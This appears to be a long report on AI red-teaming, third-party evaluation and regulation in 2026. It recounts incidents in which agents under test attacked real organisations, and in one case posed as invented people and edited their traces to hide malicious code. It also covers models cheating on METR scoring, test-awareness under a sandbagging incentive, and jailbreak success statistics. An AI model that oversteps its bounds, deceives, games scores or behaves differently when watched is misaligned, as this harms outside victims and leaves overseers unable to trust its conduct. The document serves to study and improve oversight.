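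The case also exposes a gap in safe harbors. Anthropic can permit attacks on its own systems, but not on those of its software suppliers. Cathedral says it informed those suppliers and kept their names secret for security reasons. A supplier could still sue, and Anthropic's safe harbor would be no defence. HackerOne's safe harbor has the same limit, which matters more as researchers delegate testing to AI agents that can move from one company's software to another's within hours. Anthropic requires researchers to label their traffic with their HackerOne name so that it can investigate and confirm their reports, but it may never see that label if the agent is working inside a supplier's system.

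### The UK AISI incident

In summer 2026, several invited tests went wrong more seriously. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That was an internal test, but outside testers soon found that their exercises had also reached real targets.

To measure how well models could hack, UK AISI gave AI agents a simulated network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it used its privileges as a trusted tester to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, or otherwise outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these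 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

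The agents began this activity on 25 July. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told the company on 3 August, six days later. OpenAI published its account the next day.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. One unusual run could therefore have led to several others, so these counts are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than counts from independent runs would be.

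UK AISI blamed its own set-up for part of what happened. It had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and had put some systems off limits, but had not told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Monitoring was also weak, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. The staff who caught the problem were monitoring the institute's general security.

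UK AISI's later work with GPT-6 Astra supports the point about instructions. In the simulated exercise described earlier, Astra attacked outside projects far less often when the rules were more explicit. Clear rules would probably have prevented much of the trouble in July, but even a rare attack would be unacceptable if the target were real.

### The Irregular incidents

The security firm Irregular had a different problem. Its models were not supposed to have internet access at all.

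OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and eventually reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, the first in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions wrongly described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had known about the intrusion.

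In the most damaging incident, the fictional company that the models were meant to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the target was real but continued. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. It had first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

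Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved as well. OpenAI describes much the same accident. A model mistook a real website for the fictional target, broke in through a basic weakness, and then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests, and affected third parties received notice. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

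Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human error. The firm had checked whether the name was in use but missed a little-known website. Irregular argues that the intrusions were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Every log from a hacking test is full of attacks, so an ordinary alarm would go off constantly. The firm also typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, which leaves little time to read the logs.

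Irregular traces the incidents to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. If Anthropic is right, the unlucky choice of name explains only one of them, and the open internet connection was the more basic fault.

### Who was responsible?

The two sets of incidents divide the work, and therefore the blame, differently.

| | UK AISI's test | Irregular's tests |
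|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | UK AISI | Irregular |
| Why the internet was open | UK AISI opened it on purpose | By mistake |
| What the models knew | Which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet | That they had no internet access, which was false |
| Safeguards | UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers | Developers supplied models with reduced safeguards |
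| Who noticed first | UK AISI, within about three days | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incident |

UK AISI is mostly responsible for its own test, since it built the environment, opened the connection and chose the instructions. The developers are responsible for how their models behaved, since most people taking a hacking exam would not deceive strangers just because the rules didn't forbid it.

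In the Irregular case, responsibility is shared more evenly. Irregular built a test environment that was not sealed off from the internet, and Anthropic ran models in it without their usual safeguards before anyone had checked the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have tested the internet access beforehand and monitored the logs, and it promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it later put part of the blame on misalignment too. The later view fits the evidence better, because a false instruction explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

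### Promises and repairs

UK AISI promised finer control over what its agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Staff must now justify internet access each time. The institute also began reviewing past tests for similar behaviour. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, who may lower safeguards or allow internet access, and when a tester must stop and report a problem. Irregular said it would recheck fictional names before each run, read more of its logs by hand, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

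Some results were visible by December. Irregular was testing again in time for the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about five weeks after it warned OpenAI. UK AISI based the simulated exercise it ran on Astra on its own accident. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic resumed the outside cyber evaluations it had paused, with new requirements for the organisations that run high-risk tests. It also kept searching its records, and in September it disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into somebody else's systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

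Most of the other changes concern private networks and contracts, so outsiders cannot easily confirm them. Independent reviews would help. Anthropic was in talks with METR about a review with access to all the transcripts, and UK AISI planned to have METR examine its incident. Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely. A common standard would be especially useful for internet access, since a developer, a government institute and a private firm all mishandled it within a few months.

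### Who would be liable?

Criminal charges seem unlikely. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the staff who ran these tests meant to attack only simulated computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act likewise applies only if the person knows the access is unauthorised. A tester who ignored a warning and let the attack continue would have a much weaker defence.

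An organisation that suffered losses would probably sue for negligence, arguing that the developer, the tester or both had failed to take reasonable care. Anthropic's report would help the claimant because it lists precautions that could have prevented the intrusions. The defendants could answer that the victim's own security was poor, and Irregular has already said that the website in its scenario lacked several common protections. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so a company that only had to pay for an investigation might recover little.

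In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wording seems to cover both the developer and the testing firm. They could still dispute whether they were careless and who caused what harm.

A claim over UK AISI's test would be against the British government, which people can sue for negligence much as they can a private employer. With no harm found, they could claim for little beyond the time that maintainers and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, spent on the clean-up.

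Contracts between developers and testers can decide who ultimately pays for losses, but they do not limit the rights of victims who never signed them. It would be more sensible to divide responsibility than to place it all on one side. The tester would be responsible for keeping the test environment sealed, and the developer for sending in a model with its safeguards off before anyone had verified the seal. If the tester had to cover all losses, as a developer might want, a small firm or nonprofit could go bankrupt before it had paid the victims, and others might stop offering the tests. Testers would have less reason to check their own environments if developers covered everything.

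Victims may also struggle to prove what happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the records, and may not look at them until prompted from outside. Anthropic had the transcripts of the April intrusions for about three months before it reviewed them. The two organisations it reached could not have sued, or warned their own customers, until it told them.

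## How much does a red-team result prove?

A working jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards have a flaw, but a test that finds none proves only that these testers did not find one with the time, tools and access they had. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the best result a defender can hope for is that testers try hard and still fail "to prove that the defense is broken".

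Nasr and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted attacks 96%.

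Successful attacks need checking too, because developers often use another AI model to grade the answers, and it can misclassify a vague answer as dangerous. A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Anthropic measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker using either would have got past the safeguards but received less reliable help. However, the two drops differed so much that an attacker might well find another jailbreak that hardly lowers the model's performance.

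### The rule of three

Statistics offers a way to say how much a run of failures is worth. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". After 300 failed attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

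In OpenAI's test of its "dots" agents, all 16,600 malicious emails failed. Dividing three by 16,600 gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.018%, or about one in 5,500. That is impressive, but a criminal who sent a million such emails could still succeed about 180 times without contradicting the test. The bound also covers only the kind of email that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote, and human red-teamers found other weaknesses in the same agents.

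### One serious flaw in 198,000 attempts

In January 2026 Anthropic published tests of its second generation of classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++. The bounties for the earlier versions had shown that a small number of jailbreaks is hard to interpret. This time Anthropic gave enough detail for readers to work out the uncertainty.

Participants again looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. The final version of the system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30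 hours.

The observed rate is therefore 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rule of three is for tests with no successes, but the same reasoning works for one. The equation becomes *e*^(−*np*)(1 + *np*) = 0.05, and its solution is *np* ≈ 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by 198,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.024 per thousand, or one success in roughly 42,000 attempts, so the true rate could be nearly five times the one Anthropic observed.

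Anthropic also tested three other designs. One was its implementation of the previous generation, with separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's replies. Another used a single classifier that read both together. A third used a cheap classifier to screen everything and a better one to check whatever the cheap one flagged. The final system kept the two stages, but its first stage reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The same calculation gives an upper bound for each:

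| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Observed rate per thousand | 95% upper bound per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

Anthropic said publicly that the final system had the lowest rate of successful attacks it had ever measured. That is true of the observed rates, but the upper bound on the true rate is lower for the two-stage system, because people attacked it nearly three times as often. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one appeared to be, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one flaw or none about 48% of the time. The test gives little reason to think the final system is safer than the two-stage one, but good reason to think it is about as safe for much less money,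 since it used about an eighth of the computing power.

Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but whether that is true depends on the definition. Its paper at one point defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a field. The single serious flaw worked on at least six of eight questions, so it would meet that definition. It fails only the stricter test that Anthropic used for its headline result, which required a good enough answer to all eight.

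### Why counting attempts can mislead

These bounds assume that attempts are independent, like coin tosses. The people attacking Anthropic's classifiers averaged one attempt every 32 seconds of work, so many attempts must have been small changes to the one before. Small variations on a bad idea add little to the test, so the 198,000 attempts may contain far fewer separate ideas.

Hours may be a better unit. Finding one flaw in 1,736 hours puts the upper bound on the rate at about one per 370 hours, and a small group could work that many hours in a few weeks. But hours aren't independent either, because a limited number of people of very different ability worked them. If 50 people had shared the work and one had succeeded, the upper bound on the share of such people who could break the system would be about 9%. That sounds much worse than 0.024 per thousand, though both figures would describe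 the same test.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this learning by having an AI model attack one of OpenAI's models. The attacker made either a number of separate attempts or the same number in sequence, seeing the target's response to each before trying again. The attacker that could learn succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. A formula that treats attempts as independent will therefore tend to understate how often a patient attacker succeeds.

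Sharing has an even larger effect. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, the next person to copy it may succeed on the first try. The developer can then infer almost nothing about the new success rate from the average before the discovery. The important measures are how long the first discovery takes and how quickly the developer notices it. One person needed 30 hours to find a jailbreak for the final classifier system.

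The two-stage system had the best upper bound of the four, and no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But Anthropic reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The 569,000 attempts came only from bounty participants, so a bound based on them may not hold for other attackers.

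A low success rate can also reflect the contestants more than the defence. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest in which people attacked models with and without added protection. With a filter called PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of the attempts on one of Google's models succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. Better contestants may have spent more time on the protected version, or people may have used what they had learned on the version without the filter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that many comparisons of attack success rates are between things that are not alike.

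For these reasons, some testers now report the effort needed to find a jailbreak instead of a success rate. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at UK AISI, said that every system tested had proved vulnerable. A pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress. But within six months, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, which is a real improvement even though seven hours is one working day.

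FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This result doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks altogether. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, other testers found one in GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible, since those testers may have spent more, had better access or had a better idea.

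### Are people or machines the better attackers?

If a null result depends on the attacker, it matters whether a developer used people, software or both. Two large comparisons of these methods, published nine months apart, reached opposite conclusions.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated one on 29 scenarios, each pairing a model and a defence with a task in which the attacker tries to hijack an AI agent. More than 500 people entered their contest, which offered $8,000 to the overall winner and smaller prizes to others. The automated attacker was a program that used an AI model to write attacks, score them and improve the best ones, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

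The crowd beat the program, but the paper makes clear that the comparison was uneven. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the program had one run at each, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A typical member of the crowd probably would not have beaten the program.

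In July 2026 OpenAI reported the reverse. It had trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it spends on the final stages of training a major product. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), describes a test on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

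The gap is too wide to dismiss, but some of it comes from the design. GPT-Red could rehearse against the target before submitting an attack. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without rehearsing, and much better when it could rehearse. The scoring probably matters too. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any one person succeeded, which gives a much higher figure than an average over many people.

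Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not show GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not generate. In their experiment, somebody had already chosen the scenarios, the attacker's goals and where the attack would go, and making those choices is much of the skill in red-teaming. But within a defined task, the advantage has clearly shifted towards machines since 2025, and a developer that now relied only on people would miss a great deal.

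OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. Only 0.05% of one class of GPT-Red's attacks now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly what one would expect of a model trained against the same attacker. Tests using attacks and settings that OpenAI deliberately kept out of the training are more informative. In those tests, which included some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, for good security reasons, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

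### What a report should state

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) sets out what a report needs to include for readers to interpret its results.

Testers should start with the claim they want the test to support. They might want to know the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model, and each question needs a different set-up. To find the most a model can do, testers should give it the best tools and the largest budget a capable user would have. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker the safeguards are supposed to stop. To compare models, they should hold the tools and budget constant, even if this keeps some models from doing their best.

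The report should then describe the tasks and the exact system tested, including its reasoning setting, safeguards and harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code that testers use to run the model). It should give the budget in attempts, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time and money. Finally, it should explain how the testers checked that the score measured what it appeared to measure.

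The harness can affect whether a capability shows up at all. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so the model could keep track of a long task. Harnesses also help attackers. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding tool to build a harness for their attack. They found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who had only typed prompts into a chat window might have reported that the safeguards held.

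Token budgets have an equally large effect. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two simulated networks, a company's and an industrial plant's. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The operator needed no extra skill to get this improvement, only money for more tokens.

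A capability evaluation, like a red-team exercise, can thus show that a model can do a task but not that it can't, because a model that fails may have run out of tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the institute later found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the most important for safety. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could handle cyber tasks that take a person about two hours, and with 50 million they could handle tasks that take 14 hours.

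More computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the normal compute budget. The institute now tests models at several budgets and treats a score as informative only once more computing power no longer raises it. OpenAI similarly advises that a report call a score a minimum if it is still rising when the test reaches its compute limit.

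### Cheating and test awareness

A score can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about 13 hours. Its staff then reviewed the model's successes and found that some came from cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Without those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The next case was harder. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the length of task the model could complete half the time in three ways:

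| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

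Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or cancel its release. The model still answered correctly nearly every time. That result is less reassuring because in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it thought somebody was testing its alignment, compared with 0% of matching samples without the incentive.

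More runs cannot remove this doubt. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 10,000 clean runs may be no better evidence of its ordinary behaviour than 100. Excluding the runs in which it mentions a test only partly helps, since it may suspect one without writing that down. The sample does show that the incentive itself revealed the test, so the next version needs a subtler incentive.

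METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI and its testers would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, the kind embedded evaluators are meant to have, to tell whether such a model was behaving well or hiding its misbehavior.

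### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Critics questioned whether red-teaming proves anything well before these problems became so visible. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed the research and several recent exercises. They borrowed the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but objected to companies and policymakers presenting it as an answer to every possible risk when nobody agreed on what it involved. They proposed a bank of questions to guide testers.

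Microsoft acknowledged the criticism a year later in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which noted "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well red-teaming worked and responded with lessons and case studies from the company's own exercises. Microsoft's testers tried to imitate real attacks on whole products, because tests of a model alone can miss weaknesses in the software around it. Anthropic similarly found, while developing its classifiers, that bugs in its own infrastructure could work as jailbreaks by letting messages bypass the classifiers.

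Practice in 2026 answers a good part of the charge that red-teaming is theatre. OpenAI's list of what a report should contain includes much of what the 2024 critics wanted. Anthropic's classifier paper, published four months before that list, already gives the system, the number of attempts, the hours, the prizes and the definition of success. It also includes the footnote about the experts who broke the two-stage system, which a paper written for show would have left out. Red-teaming also changes products. SecureBio's findings, for example, led OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

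Other parts of the criticism still stand. OpenAI's guidance is voluntary, and it lets testers omit details for security or confidentiality. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where test awareness does the most damage. The failure of four unnamed firms to find a serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence until readers know how many people tried and for how long. Majumdar and colleagues would add that red-teaming, however well reported, is only a small part of what AI safety needs.

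The guidance also does not specify how good a result has to be. A developer can report that its safeguards survived 1,700 hours of attack without having said beforehand how many hours would be enough. If it sets the standard after seeing the result, almost any result can pass. FAR.AI's measure would make it easier to set a standard in advance, for example by requiring that no universal jailbreak cost less than a stated sum. That sum would have to depend on the attacker the developer has in mind. A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone amateur, but it would hardly deter a criminal group that expected to make millions from a cyberattack.

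## What do laws require developers to test and disclose?

Laws on frontier models mostly let developers decide which tests to run and what counts as a good result. The European Union requires developers to run adversarial tests on their most powerful models and document the results. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose what testing they did. New York's version of that law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. Only China sets pass marks, which mainly cover political and other banned content.

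### The European Union's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

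The developer must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's list of technical documents includes a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a developer can do all its red-teaming in-house. The developer must give these documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but the Act does not require it to publish its test results.

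These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains these powers article by article. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million.

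The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. 高 reports that this law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the dates for the testing duties on general-purpose models.

### When the Code of Practice brings in outsiders

Article 55 is only a page long, so the Commission had independent experts write the details in a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

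The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Besides doing its own evaluations, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in model testing, keep information secure, and agree to protect the developer's secrets.

One of the two exceptions lets a signatory skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is at least as safe, in that respect, as one that has already been fully assessed. The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which must be no higher for the new model. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but a model that sets new benchmark records would struggle to qualify.

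The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a lot because so few organisations can test frontier models. A company could also make the exception more likely to apply by offering unattractive terms, although it must justify the absence of outside evaluators to the AI Office.

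The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio had two and a half weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, both less than the suggested time. The 20 business days are only an example, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code.

Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards, and promise not to sue those who test in good faith. This promise resembles the legal half of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

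A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents, its safety framework and a Model Report. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market and contains the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators and the company's case for release. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

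Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta therefore has no commitment under the Code to use outside evaluators, but Article 55 still binds it.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have their documents ready by then. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge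 of technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's accidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough, so it questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and questioned Anthropic about the break-ins at three organisations. Virkkunen said the questions concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

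Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One obstacle to coverage is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market. The exclusion fits an experimental model in a laboratory test, but it is harder to apply to a model that customers were already using when an outside firm tested it. The answer matters well beyond these two cases because the most dangerous tests usually take place before release.

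Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. 高 describes the whistleblower channel as open to people who work with AI providers, which would include outside testers. Published accounts of enforcement up to early December mention no fines.

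### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its requirements apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish little more than its contact details, the release date, and the model's languages and intended uses.

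A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The developer chooses what to write about each subject. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

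The company must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so pre-release testing does not require a report.

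SB 53 requires companies to disclose outside testing but not to arrange any. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law did not require Anthropic to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1, for example. But a company must follow its own published framework, so a promise to use outside evaluators becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. This gives companies a reason to word such promises carefully or leave them out.

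The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could be liable for inventing a red-team result but would not be liable for accurately reporting a weak test, even if the report reassured readers more than it should.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The office must limit access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies can also black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They must keep the originals for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why.

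A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue over one. The maximum EU fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is 300 times as large.

### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also includes losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen or tampered with, if this causes death or injury.

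A developer must report an incident that caused no harm only if a model deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

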